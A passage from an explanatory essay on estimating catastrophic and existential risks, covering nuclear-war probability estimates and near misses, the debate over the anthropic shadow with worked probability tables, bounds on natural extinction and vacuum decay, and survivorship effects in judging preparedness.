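|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Nuclear war from a crisis like Cuba | Rate of crises times chances of escalation | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war from a false alarm | Fault trees | 0.001% to 7% |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war by any of three routes | Bayes's theorem and history | Just over 1% |
| Hellman, newer | Major nuclear war | Ruling out extremes | About 1% (0.3% to 3%) |
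| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | More than 10 million deaths | Survey | About 0.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | Survey | About 0.05% |

Beard compares four estimates and reports the ranges for two of them, the 2008 estimate and the one by Barrett and colleagues. Beard says with some confidence that the risk of a nuclear war starting is around 0.1% a year and could be considerably higher. The agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they cover different events and rely on many of the same incidents despite using different methods.

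Much of the disagreement about the risk of nuclear war comes from differing estimates of the chance that a crisis will escalate. One crisis on the scale of Cuba in 66 years suggests a rate of about 1.5% a year. President Kennedy put the odds of war in that crisis at between one in three and even, which would imply an annual risk of 0.5% to 0.8% from such crises. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, which would imply an annual risk of about 0.015%. Although both men took part in the same meetings, their estimates imply annual risks that differ by a factor of up to 50.

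Hellman's lower limit has the same weakness. He reasons that at a risk of 0.1% a year, current policies could continue for about a thousand years before the danger became large, and that about fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis would occur in that time. He thinks at least one would probably lead to nuclear war. But if Bundy was right, the world would get through all fifteen without nuclear war about 86% of the time.

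Other researchers have avoided giving a single number. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 scenarios and lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to war, as a first step towards an estimate. If all 60 had been independent and equally dangerous, surviving them would rule out only a chance of escalation above about 5% per incident. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) does not try to estimate the current risks. That seems defensible, though a government still has to act on some view of the risk.

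### Which near misses become known

A near miss leaves witnesses, but they may keep quiet for decades. The public did not learn until 1992 that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, and did not learn about the submarine's nuclear torpedo until 2002. Most of Kennedy's advisers had at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion, and none of them knew about these weapons. Their estimates of the danger therefore left out two of the most likely ways for the crisis to turn nuclear.

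Reporting of close calls is also uneven. Historians know a great deal about American incidents because the United States has declassified many of its records. China, Pakistan and North Korea have released far less, so a short list of known close calls is poor evidence that their weapons are safer. In March 2022, a technical malfunction during maintenance launched an Indian missile into Pakistan. India could hardly have hidden that launch, but it might have kept the malfunction secret if the missile had landed in an empty part of its own territory.

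Some missing incidents matter more than others. If historians discovered a hundred more false alarms that officers had dismissed in seconds, the estimated rate of near misses would rise and the estimated chance of each one escalating would fall, so the estimated risk of war would barely change. One more case of a single officer holding back a launch would matter much more, because it would show how few barriers there sometimes were.

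Writers are also most likely to exaggerate these near misses. Newspapers call Petrov the man who saved the world, but other people would have had to believe his report before launching anything. Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, appears on many lists of near misses, including Beard's, because Soviet leaders supposedly mistook it for preparations for a real attack. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles argues from Eastern bloc records that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack, which would mean that one of the most famous near misses of the Cold War did not come very close to war.

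## The anthropic shadow and the case against it

Some near misses stayed secret for decades, but nobody could ever learn of a catastrophe that had killed everyone, however common such catastrophes are. A geologist, for example, could not find traces of an eruption that had ended all life on Earth. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of histories that we could not observe because they would have prevented our existence. It results from an *observation selection effect*, a limit on the evidence people can see that arises because observers need certain conditions to exist.

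Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this limit distorts estimates of danger. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars by counting past events. But observers always look back on a past in which no catastrophe wiped out their ancestors, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that these counts systematically understate how common the deadliest events are.

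Thomas argues that the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks, and several other writers have reached the same conclusion with different arguments. The shadow argument is appealing because humanity appears to fail the test that identifies most survivorship bias. Nobody would have examined humanity if it had died out, just as Thomas's David, with his ten centenarians, could not have met anyone who had died of a heart attack at 60.

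### Where the figure of 5.5 comes from

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had already worked out the model behind the claim. The model covers a period in which there may be one huge eruption, like that of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. The eruption happens with probability *P*, and if it does, humanity survives with probability *Q*.

Humanity can reach the end of the period in two ways. There may be no eruption, which has probability 1−*P*, or there may be an eruption that people survive, which has probability *PQ*. The chance that a survivor will find an eruption in the past is therefore

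*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Ćirković sets *P* at 0.5 and *Q* at 0.1. Among 1,000 Earths with these odds, an eruption would strike 500 and leave people alive on only 50 of them. People would also be alive on the 500 Earths that had no eruption. Of the 550 Earths with people, 50, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, 5.5 times as high.

In general, the true chance exceeds the survivors' estimate by a factor of (1−*P*+*PQ*)/*Q*. For a rarer eruption, with *P* and *Q* both at 0.1, the factor is 9.1. The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković concludes that if events nobody could survive are possible, we can have no confidence in predictions from the past.

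The arithmetic is correct, and Thomas does not dispute it. But it shows what survivors will find for a known value of *P*, whereas a geologist knows how many eruptions there were and wants to estimate *P*.

### How the two effects cancel

Thomas extends the model to many generations, with a chance *P* of an eruption before each. Jack belongs to a late generation and knows *Q*. He counts the eruptions in the geological record and finds that none was fatal, as he must. Thomas argues that Jack should expect the true chance of an eruption to be close to the observed frequency, exactly as if he were counting heads in a series of coin flips.

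Two effects pull Jack's estimate of the chance of an eruption in opposite directions. His survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, because frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone by now. But whatever the true chance is, survivors will probably have seen fewer eruptions than it would predict, which suggests that the true chance is higher than the observed frequency. Thomas claims that someone who accounts for both effects will estimate the chance to be the observed frequency.

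Suppose *Q* is 0.1, and Jack looks back over 11 periods and finds one eruption. If he multiplied his observed frequency of 1 in 11 by 5.5, he would put the chance of an eruption at 1 in 2. Here is how well 1 in 11 and 1 in 2 each account for what he knows.

| | If the chance is 1 in 11 | If the chance is 1 in 2 | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1 in 11, by about 281 to 1 |
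| Given survival, there was exactly one eruption | 9.9% | 38.6% | 1 in 2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The argument for the shadow uses only the middle row. Jack has to multiply it by the first row, and the result strongly favours the lower chance. An observer immune to eruptions who saw one in 11 periods would also favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1.

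The agreement is exact for any numbers. If there were *k* eruptions in *n* periods, the probability of that history with no fatal eruption is

(number of ways to place *k* eruptions in *n* periods) × *P*^*k* × (1−*P*)^(*n*−*k*) × *Q*^*k*

The last factor, the chance that none of the *k* eruptions was fatal, does not contain *P*. It therefore multiplies the probability of Jack's evidence by the same amount for every value of *P*, and cancels when he compares one value with another. Once he knows how many eruptions there were, he learns nothing more about how often they happen from having survived them. This is also true if he doesn't know *Q*, provided that his prior beliefs about *P* and *Q* are independent. In that case he does learn something about *Q* from surviving, since each eruption that people live through is some evidence that eruptions are survivable.

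Thomas compares the mistake to *base-rate neglect*, in which people focus on a test result and forget how likely the condition was beforehand. Suppose 999 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test wrongly clears 1% of those who have it. A negative result is strong evidence of health, yet of the roughly 11 people in 1,000 who test negative, about 10 will be ill. Similarly, learning that there was one eruption raises Jack's estimate, but the estimate starts very low because he already knows that people survived.

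Ćirković and colleagues say that history is worthless in the extreme case, where every eruption is fatal. Jack then knows without looking that there were no eruptions. On Thomas's view, he should still conclude that *P* is close to zero, and the rule of three applies as usual, so 1,000 periods without an eruption rule out a chance above about 0.3%. The observed frequency of zero is very likely an underestimate, but so is the observed frequency of heads for a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row.

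A version of the shadow argument concerns time instead of eruptions. If intelligent life takes billions of years to evolve, any intelligent observer will look back on billions of years without a fatal catastrophe. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in a 2005 *Nature* paper, which Thomas quotes, that Earth's survival so far can't rule out even a hazard that typically sterilises a cosmic neighbourhood every thousand years. Thomas gives the same kind of reply as before. The chance that a species has survived until now and contains observers is the chance that it survived, multiplied by the chance that it has produced observers given that it survived. If the second chance does not depend on the hazard, it cancels out, and the long safe past counts as ordinary evidence.

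### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

The algebra treats Jack's survival like any other fact. A defender of the shadow can object that his survival is special, because Jack could never have observed the alternative.

Thomas discusses someone who does learn nothing for this reason. Sarah fishes a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Her catch is little evidence about smaller fish, because she could not have caught any. But if she knew that somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be excellent evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone doesn't determine what her evidence shows. She also has to consider why she has this net, just as Jack has to consider why anyone exists in his generation.

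Thomas then introduces Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. She belongs to the same generation as Jack, knows everything he knows about Earth's history, and wants to estimate how often Earth's volcanoes erupt. A fatal eruption on Earth would not have prevented Jill from existing, and she would have found a dead planet. She could have observed any of Earth's possible histories, so she can use the observed frequency without correction.

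Jack should reach a different answer from Jill only if his evidence differs from hers. They know the same geology, and each knows that both of them exist. The only difference is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. Thomas thinks that, whatever the chance of an eruption, someone with only their shared evidence should consider themselves equally likely to be Jack or Jill. Learning "I am Jack" therefore can't favour one eruption rate over another.

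Jill's position also shows what is wrong with comparing humanity to a company in a magazine. She looked at her neighbouring planet, and would have done so whether or not it had survived, rather than searching the sky for a survivor to study.

### A blue sky and two guns

In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Crisford removes death from the example. On an imaginary planet, a certain kind of catastrophe never kills everyone but sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue. The same factoring shows that the inhabitants can ignore its colour once they have counted the catastrophes. Planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than average, which might suggest that their records understate the danger, but a blue sky is also evidence that catastrophes are rare.

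The sky and volcano cases differ only in that nobody could see the volcano's equivalent of a green sky. Anyone defending the anthropic shadow would have to argue that people should treat their own existence as certain and never learn anything from it. Crisford tests this idea with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, points it at their own head, pulls the trigger and survives. Crisford asks whether the player has learned which gun it is.

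Someone who refuses to learn from survival has to say no, and should be willing to swap guns for a trivial reward before a second round. Keeping the same gun gives a player about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, because survival depends on picking the safer gun at the start. A player who swaps is certain to use the dangerous gun once, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 1,000. The same reasoning would mislead people choosing between two planets, knowing only that one had far more catastrophes than the other. They should stay on the planet where they evolved with few catastrophes in their past, but anyone who ignored survival might move.

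Crisford adds an argument from physics. Several physical constants seem to lie in the narrow ranges that allow life, and some physicists and philosophers take this as evidence that there are many universes with different constants. If existence could never be surprising, this fine-tuning would need no explanation and could not be evidence for anything. People who already reject the argument for many universes can accept that conclusion, so the example of the guns is the stronger argument.

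### What people would decide in advance

The example of the two guns shows that ignoring survival as evidence can be harmful. Doing so is also inconsistent, because people who expect to do it would want to stop themselves.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be harmless or deadly. A harmless coin always lands tails. A deadly coin lands heads half the time, and heads kills whoever flipped it. A player has flipped seven tails and can buy insurance that pays their family £100 if the next flip is fatal. A player who learns nothing from survival still thinks the coin has a 50% chance of being deadly. They therefore put the chance of dying on the next flip at 25% and would pay up to £25 for the insurance.

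Suppose 1,000 players decide, before their first flip, what they would pay for the insurance if they survived seven flips. About 500 of them have harmless coins and will all survive that long, as will about 4 of the 500 with deadly coins. About 2 of these 504 survivors will die on the next flip, so the insurance is worth about 39p. Every player who cares about their family would leave instructions to pay no more than that. A player who later pays £25 is breaking a sensible plan, even though the plan already allowed for everything that has happened.

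This argument works for anyone who was alive before the danger began, such as an adult in 1950 thinking about nuclear war. It works less well for asteroids that might have struck before humans evolved, since nobody existed then to make a plan.

In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight (2024) explains why sensible people disagree about what survival shows by describing two dinner parties where guests have to play a game with a revolver. At the first, the revolver is either fully loaded or empty, so a guest who survives knows it is empty. At the second, every revolver has bullets in half its chambers, so a guest who survives learns nothing about it. The host then offers a bet that wins $40 or loses $60, depending on the gun. Guests should accept the bet at the first party and refuse it at the second.

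The difference comes from how uncertain each guest was about the gun beforehand. Death does not explain it, because both guests would have died if the gun had fired. Each guest would decide the same way if they instead fired into the ground and went home when a gun went off.

Dynomight applies this to someone who thought in 1962 that nuclear war had a 1% chance each year. If that person thought the true figure could be much higher or lower, 62 years without nuclear war should lower the estimate to 0.637%. If the person was almost certain of the figure, it should fall only to 0.986%. The Shuttle managers' estimate barely changed for the same reason. When people say that a survivor's record proves nothing because the dead can't report, they may mean that they already have strong reasons to think the activity is dangerous. That can be a good argument, but it doesn't depend on whether failure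 would have killed the observers.

### The case for counting only survivors

In the comments on Crisford's essay, Jonas Moss defended the shadow mathematically. An observer who could watch every planet, including those where life ended, would have a bird's-eye view and could use the full probability of each history. People on a planet have only a worm's-eye view, because they will never see a history in which they are absent. Moss argued that they should therefore use the probability of their record *given* that they survived. In the example of 11 periods, this means using only the middle row of the table, which favours an eruption chance of 1 in 2.

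Moss supported this with a thought experiment in which someone searches through worlds until they find one with a blue sky, then gives another person that world's record of catastrophes. The recipient was always going to get a record from a blue-sky world, so the colour of the sky carries no information, and the record needs correcting. Moss saw no relevant difference between the recipient and a person who can only ever find themselves alive.

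The story is right about the case it describes. If Jill had surveyed thousands of planets with the same unknown eruption rate and picked one that was still inhabited, she should use Ćirković's proposed correction, because she would have chosen her planet after the outcome was known, as the magazine chose its shipping company. Crisford replied that no such choice occurs when there is only one world, because nobody keeps looking until they find a survivor. If life on that world had ended, there would have been no record, nor anyone to read it.

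The second round with the guns changed Moss's mind. Someone who takes the worm's-eye view treats survival as certain when learning from the past, but has to treat death as possible when deciding whether to pull the trigger again. Moss concluded that a person can't coherently switch between the two, and marked the original comment as no longer endorsed. Moss was still uncomfortable with pretending that anyone could have observed their own non-existence. The discomfort is understandable, but Jack needs only to compare how probable his actual evidence is under different eruption rates, and he can do that without this pretence.

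### Many worlds and the choice of reference class

The defence is stronger if there really are many inhabited worlds. Some will then have survivors even if the hazard is very high, and a person might be any one of those survivors. Philosophers work out what such a person should believe by using rules for reasoning about one's own place among observers, two of which have become standard.

According to the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), a person should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, called the *reference class*. This might be all humans, all intelligent beings or a narrower group. According to the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), a person's existence also favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number.

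SSA and SIA lead to different conclusions in the *doomsday argument*. Suppose the number of humans who will ever live is either 100 billion or 100 trillion, with even odds, and a woman learns that she is the 50 billionth. Under SSA, she was 1,000 times as likely to have that place in the smaller population, so she should expect humanity to end fairly soon. Under SIA, her existence already favours the larger population by 1,000 to 1, so the two factors cancel and the odds stay even.

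To see what the rules imply about survival, suppose a world goes through one crisis, which has either a 10% or a 95% chance of killing everyone, with even odds between the two. If the world survives, as many people will live after the crisis as lived before it. A woman finds herself living after the crisis. The table gives her odds in favour of the 10% risk, first if hers is the only inhabited world, and then if there are a great many, all facing the same risk.

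| Rule | One inhabited world | Many worlds with the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, reference class of everyone who ever lives | 18 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| SSA, reference class of people living after the crisis | 18 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| SIA | 18 to 1 | 18 to 1 |

With one world, all three rows match the ordinary calculation, so neither rule produces a shadow. The chance that anyone will be alive after the crisis is 90% at the lower risk and 5% at the higher risk, a ratio of 18.

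With many worlds, the broad reference class weakens the evidence without removing it. At the lower risk, about 47% of everyone who ever lives would live after the crisis, compared with about 5% at the higher risk. Only the narrow reference class produces the full shadow. Everyone in it lives after the crisis, whatever the risk, so the woman learns nothing about the risk from being alive then.

Crisford therefore concludes that the shadow depends on assuming both that there are very many inhabited worlds and that the reference class contains only observers at the same point in history as us. The first assumption seems reasonable to him. The second is hard even to state outside a toy model, because "the same point" could mean 4.5 billion years into a planet's history, 3.7 billion years into the history of life or 100,000 years after the first language. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom rejects the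 doomsday argument because it persuades only people who use a particular, very broad reference class. Crisford applies the same standard to the paper Bostrom co-wrote, since the shadow depends just as heavily on a very narrow reference class.

The example also relies on the worlds sharing one risk, since having many worlds makes survival uninformative only about a danger they all face equally. Suppose instead that half of 1,000 worlds have a 10% risk and half have a 95% risk. About 450 of the safer worlds survive and about 25 of the more dangerous ones. Even with the narrow reference class, the odds are about 18 to 1 that a randomly chosen survivor lives on a safer world.

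Thomas does not think the answer should depend on any of this. He accepts that someone who did not yet know who they were would have to consider how many people might exist. If they then learned that they were Jacob, that would favour a world of 10 people over a world of 100 by a factor of ten. They could match their beliefs to a coin's known chance of landing heads either before learning who they were or afterwards, but not always both. Thomas prefers to match them afterwards, in the ordinary case where people know who they are. He accepts whatever this implies for the bizarre case where they don't. Otherwise, nobody could judge how likely a coin was to land heads without first estimating how many people would exist after heads and how many after tails. He admits this choice is controversial.

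### Nuclear fine-tuning

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology* (Reed, 2022), a student research project at the University of Puget Sound, compares Cold War close calls to the physical constants that allow life. In each case, a string of lucky results seems to need an explanation. Some people infer from the constants that God designed the universe, and some infer from the close calls that nuclear safeguards work. Reed argues that if the existence of many universes would undermine the first inference, it undermines the second as well.

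Reed takes the existence of many worlds as a premise, including alternative versions of Earth. A nuclear war would not have to kill everyone for the argument to work. If a fraction *X* of worlds has had a war, and a world after a war has *A* people on average while a world without one has *B*, the share of all people who live in worlds that have had a war is

*AX* / (*AX* + *B*(1−*X*))

Suppose a nuclear war kills 95% of a world's population. If half of all worlds have had one, only about 5% of people live in those worlds. Even if 95% of worlds have had one, about half of all people live in worlds that escaped. Reed concludes that people should not be surprised to see no nuclear war in their past, however likely such a war was.

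This shows that a peaceful history is compatible with a very high risk, but someone judging the risk needs to know how much more probable such a history would be if the risk were low. If the risk of war is again either 10% or 95%, a person picked at random from everyone alive in the 2020s, across all worlds, would have a 99% chance of seeing no past war at the lower risk and a 51% chance at the higher one. Peace would then favour the lower risk by only about 2 to 1, instead of 18 to 1. If the reference class also included people from before the nuclear age, and they were as numerous as the later population would be without a war, the ratio would rise to about 10 to 1.

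Reed's argument therefore has some force for people who accept many worlds, SSA and a reference class limited to the present decade. But it gives them no reason to think the risk was high. Reed gets a high risk by treating four close calls as coin flips, which gives a 6% chance of surviving them all, and then assuming, for the sake of argument, a 95% chance of global catastrophe before 2020. Such probabilities have to come from studying the incidents themselves, as with any near miss.

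### What a person's existence can show

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose a rule called Full Indexical Conditioning, which gives existence very little weight in one important case. Under this rule, a reasoner, Alice, takes into account that someone with exactly her memories exists and that she is the one doing the reasoning, as if somebody had selected her from all observers.

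They use the rule to ask what Alice's existence shows about how common intelligent life is. The more observers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will have exactly Alice's memories. But the chance of selecting her from among them falls in the same proportion. The two factors cancel as long as there is at least one observer. If there are *N* suitable places for life and observers arise at each with probability *x*, all that remains is the chance that they arise somewhere:

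1 − (1−*x*)^*N*

This is the formula for the chance that at least one of several companies survives, and it has the same consequence. With a million suitable places, Alice's existence is strong evidence against values of *x* far below one in a million but does little to favor one higher value over another. Without the selection step, she could sit in a cell all her life and, from reasonable-looking priors, become 99.9% sure that life arises in more than one suitable place in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues regard that as a mistake, and critics of SIA make the same complaint about its preference for crowded universes.

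They do not apply their rule to the rate of catastrophes. Extending it suggests the answer depends on whether anyone was alive before the danger came.

In the crisis example, people lived both before and after the crisis, so the rule gives odds of 18 to 1 for a single world and about 10 to 1 for many worlds with a shared risk, the same as SSA with the broad reference class. Brewer and colleagues argue that any reference class works if it is large enough for the question, and that a smaller one gives wrong answers. A question about how many people get past a crisis seems to need a class that includes those who lived before it, which would rule out the narrow class that the shadow requires. Brewer and colleagues also remark that someone who lived through a worldwide calamity would have some evidence that a large share of humanity had survived.

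Catastrophes in the distant past are different, because a planet that lost all its life before intelligence evolved never had any observers, so even the broadest reference class contains only survivors. If very many planets faced the same unknown hazard, some would produce observers at almost any level of hazard, and Alice would learn almost nothing from being alive. She would be left with the middle row of Jack's table, and Ćirković's proposed correction would apply in full. On this reading, Crisford's second assumption does no harm when the danger came before any observers.

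The assumption of a shared hazard still matters. Planets differ in their volcanoes and in how many asteroids cross their orbits, and most observers will have evolved on the safer ones. To the extent that these hazards are local, Earth's record remains a fair guide to its own danger, even under the rule that Brewer and colleagues propose. The anthropic shadow is most plausible for a hazard that the laws of physics would make the same everywhere. One candidate is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy every planet nearby and prevent new ones from forming.

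Thomas would reject the shadow even there, because Jack knows that *this* planet survived, not just that some planet did. Similarly, the shipowner who followed one company from its first winter knew that this particular company had survived, while the reader of the magazine profile knew only that some company had. People on Earth neither followed it from the beginning nor chose it from a list of survivors, and philosophers still disagree about whether their position is more like the shipowner's or the reader's.

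## Judging civilizations by their survival

The argument over the anthropic shadow matters only as far as it changes estimates of danger. Two research groups have estimated the risk from natural catastrophes and corrected for the fact that only survivors can make such estimates. Thomas rejects both corrections, though they mostly change the estimates by less than a factor of two.

### A planet that formed late

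Around 2000, some people feared that a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, might destroy the Earth. Its collisions might conceivably create a black hole, produce a "strangelet" that turned ordinary matter into more of itself, or set off vacuum decay. A group of physicists replied that cosmic rays were far more likely than the accelerator to cause such disasters, if they were possible at all. This sounds reassuring because the Earth is still here.

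In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, the long version of their *Nature* paper, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) thought the Earth's survival was incomplete reassurance, because people would find themselves on a surviving planet however rare such planets were. They looked first for objects whose destruction would not have harmed us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years. A planet that had done so would have vanished from sight, but its gravity would still affect its neighbours. This check does not work for vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy something else before it reached them.

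They used the date of the Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to assess the risk of vacuum decay. Suppose half of all habitable planets formed after 5 billion years and half after 9 billion, and that observers take equally long to evolve on both. Observers can evolve on the later planets only if their part of space stays intact for 4 billion years longer. If decay strikes once in a billion years on average, an early planet is about 55 times as likely to produce observers, and only one observer in 56 will live on a late planet. If it strikes once in 4 billion years, 27% of observers will live on late planets. Finding ourselves on a late planet is therefore evidence against frequent catastrophes, even though we could not have found ourselves on a destroyed one.

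Tegmark and Bostrom did this calculation with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date. If the average interval between catastrophes were under 2.5 billion years, less than 5% of observers would live on planets that formed as late as ours. At 99.9% confidence, the lower limit on the interval is 1.1 billion years, which gives their main result of at most about one sterilizing catastrophe per billion years. They did not need to know how long intelligence takes to evolve, because that delay lowers every planet's chance of producing observers by the same factor.

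Thomas objects that this method assumes observers evolved and uses only the Earth's late formation as evidence, when the existence of observers is also evidence that catastrophes are rare. The full evidence is that no vacuum decay has reached this part of space in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. If the average interval between such events is τ billion years, the probability of this is *e*^(−13.7/τ), which falls to 5% when τ is about 4.5. He gives only this 95% limit, but the same formula yields the limits at other confidence levels.

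| Confidence | Lower limit on the interval, Tegmark and Bostrom | Lower limit from Thomas's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

Even for vacuum decay, it matters little who is right, because the lowest figure in the table still implies a risk below 1 in 10 million over the next century.

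### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated the total risk from all natural causes, including unknown ones. Fossils show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−μ*t*). Humanity would have had about one chance in a million of lasting this long at an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, and about one chance in ten at 1 in 87,000. They conclude that the true annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 67,000.

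Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, tightens the one-in-ten bound to 1 in 870,000. That assumes our species faces no more natural danger than earlier *Homo* species did.

The observer selection problem arises because science may take a long time to develop. If it does, anyone able to date a fossil belongs to a species with a long past, even if most species like it died out early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried four models of how a species comes to study its own record.

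In the first model, developing science takes one lucky step, such as a mutation that makes language possible, and the step is equally likely in any year. Even if this step normally takes far longer than 200,000 years, the bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens to 1 in 12,000, and 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The effect is small because the species that develop science in a dangerous world would do so early. If species typically lasted 1,000 years, the few that developed science before dying out would have done so in about 1,000 years, so their record of survival would be short. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument about late-forming planets relies on the same idea.

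The second and third models make early science less likely, either because the chance of the step rises with time or because several steps have to happen in sequence, so they can distort the record more. In the fourth model, science takes a fixed time to develop. If it takes exactly 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years count as evidence, and the rule of three excludes only an annual risk above about 1 in 1,700. If it takes exactly 200,000 years, the record doesn't rule out any level of annual risk.

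Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find the fixed schedule implausible. A species that faced extinction every 10,000 years on average would need extraordinary luck to last 200,000 years, and anyone who allows for that much luck should also allow that science might have developed early. They point out that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is some evidence that human development doesn't follow a fixed schedule, though making art takes far less knowledge than dating fossils.

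Thomas makes the same objection as he did about vacuum decay. The time science takes to develop does not depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels out once the arrival of observers also counts as evidence. The original bounds then hold again under all four models, including the fixed schedule. The dispute therefore makes a large difference only if science develops on a nearly fixed schedule.

Extinction rates in other species provide a check that avoids the dispute, because our existence did not depend on how many of them died out. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. That rate is well within the bounds drawn from our own species, but it is higher than the bound of 1 in 870,000 drawn from the genus, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on that tightest bound.

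### Dangers that people have made

These bounds cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over the whole record. The 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed exclude an annual risk of natural extinction above 0.0015%. Nuclear rivalry has lasted only 77 years, which is compatible with an annual risk of nuclear war of up to 3.8%, and the nuclear hazard has not stayed constant even over that period.

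Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate how large such a danger could be with Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in war. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk in 1962 was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on all natural risks. Both inputs are guesses, and with Bundy's estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of war, the risk would be 1 in 100,000, below even the 1 in 87,000 bound. The long record of surviving natural risks gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

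Humanity's record of survival can help a little in judging dangers that are partly natural. Anyone who puts the annual risk of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 has to explain how modern conditions, such as air travel, have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous as they were for our ancestors.

The natural record covers the possible danger from the Brookhaven accelerator, which is unusual for a man-made danger. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war and engineered microbes from their bound, but they include accelerators because cosmic rays produce similar collisions. According to the Brookhaven report, natural events would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. A natural rate of one catastrophe per billion years therefore implies an annual risk of at most one in a trillion from accelerators. No natural process provides a comparable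 test of a nuclear arsenal. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, note that human extinction from any cause would require events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent, which leaves deep uncertainty.

### The anti-preparedness paradox

A civilization can influence some of the risks it faces, and may judge its choices by its own survival. Grace Kind's essay *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) compares two civilizations. One spends heavily on finding and deflecting asteroids, stops every impact and considers its policy a success. The other spends nothing. If no asteroid comes, it also considers its policy a success, and if one does come, nobody survives to judge the policy. Kind concludes that neglecting a danger makes it appear less likely, and that people should be highly sceptical of neglectful strategies towards extinction risks.

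Suppose there are 1,000 civilizations of each kind, that an asteroid always destroys an undefended one, and that defences always work. Asteroids arrive at random, on average either once every 1,000 years or once every million years.

| After 1,000 years | One asteroid per 1,000 years | One asteroid per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared civilizations that survive | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prepared civilizations that have deflected an asteroid | 632 | 1 |
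| Neglectful civilizations that survive | 368 | 999 |
| Surviving neglectful civilizations that have met an asteroid | 0 | 0 |

A neglectful survivor has met no asteroids in either column, but its history is still evidence about how often they come. For someone who has followed one neglectful civilization from the start, its survival favours the lower rate by 2.7 to 1. A prepared civilization that has seen no asteroids has equally strong evidence for the lower rate. Neglect makes the danger look smaller when someone compares the survivors, because at the higher rate the prepared ones will have deflected about 1,000 asteroids in total and the neglectful ones will have met none.

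Survival without asteroid defences is never evidence that neglect protects anyone, because a civilization is at least as likely to survive with defences as without them, however often asteroids strike. Survival can support neglect only as evidence that asteroids are so rare that stopping them may cost more than it is worth. A civilization can check how rare they are against craters and telescope surveys without risking its existence.

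Kind is therefore right to distrust the track record of neglect, but a neglectful policy can still be reasonable. In the second column, 999 of the 1,000 neglectful civilizations survived and saved the money. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a figure of about one impact on Earth every 6 million years for asteroids at least 5 kilometres across, which makes the chance of one in a given century about 1 in 60,000. Whether that justifies a defence depends on its cost and on how much a civilization is worth, and we can't learn either from past survival.

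### Which civilizations could anyone detect?

A fair test of preparedness would compare many real civilizations, including those that died out. Astronomers have not confirmed any beyond Earth, but they have worked out which kinds they would be most likely to find.

A search for extraterrestrial civilizations is more likely to find those that last longer. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, compare the search to a walk through an old forest. Trees that reach 1,000 years might be 1% of all trees that ever grow there but 10% of those standing on any given day. Similarly, if 99 civilizations last 1,000 years each and one lasts a million, and they arise at random times, the long-lived one accounts for about 91% of the combined time in which they could be found.

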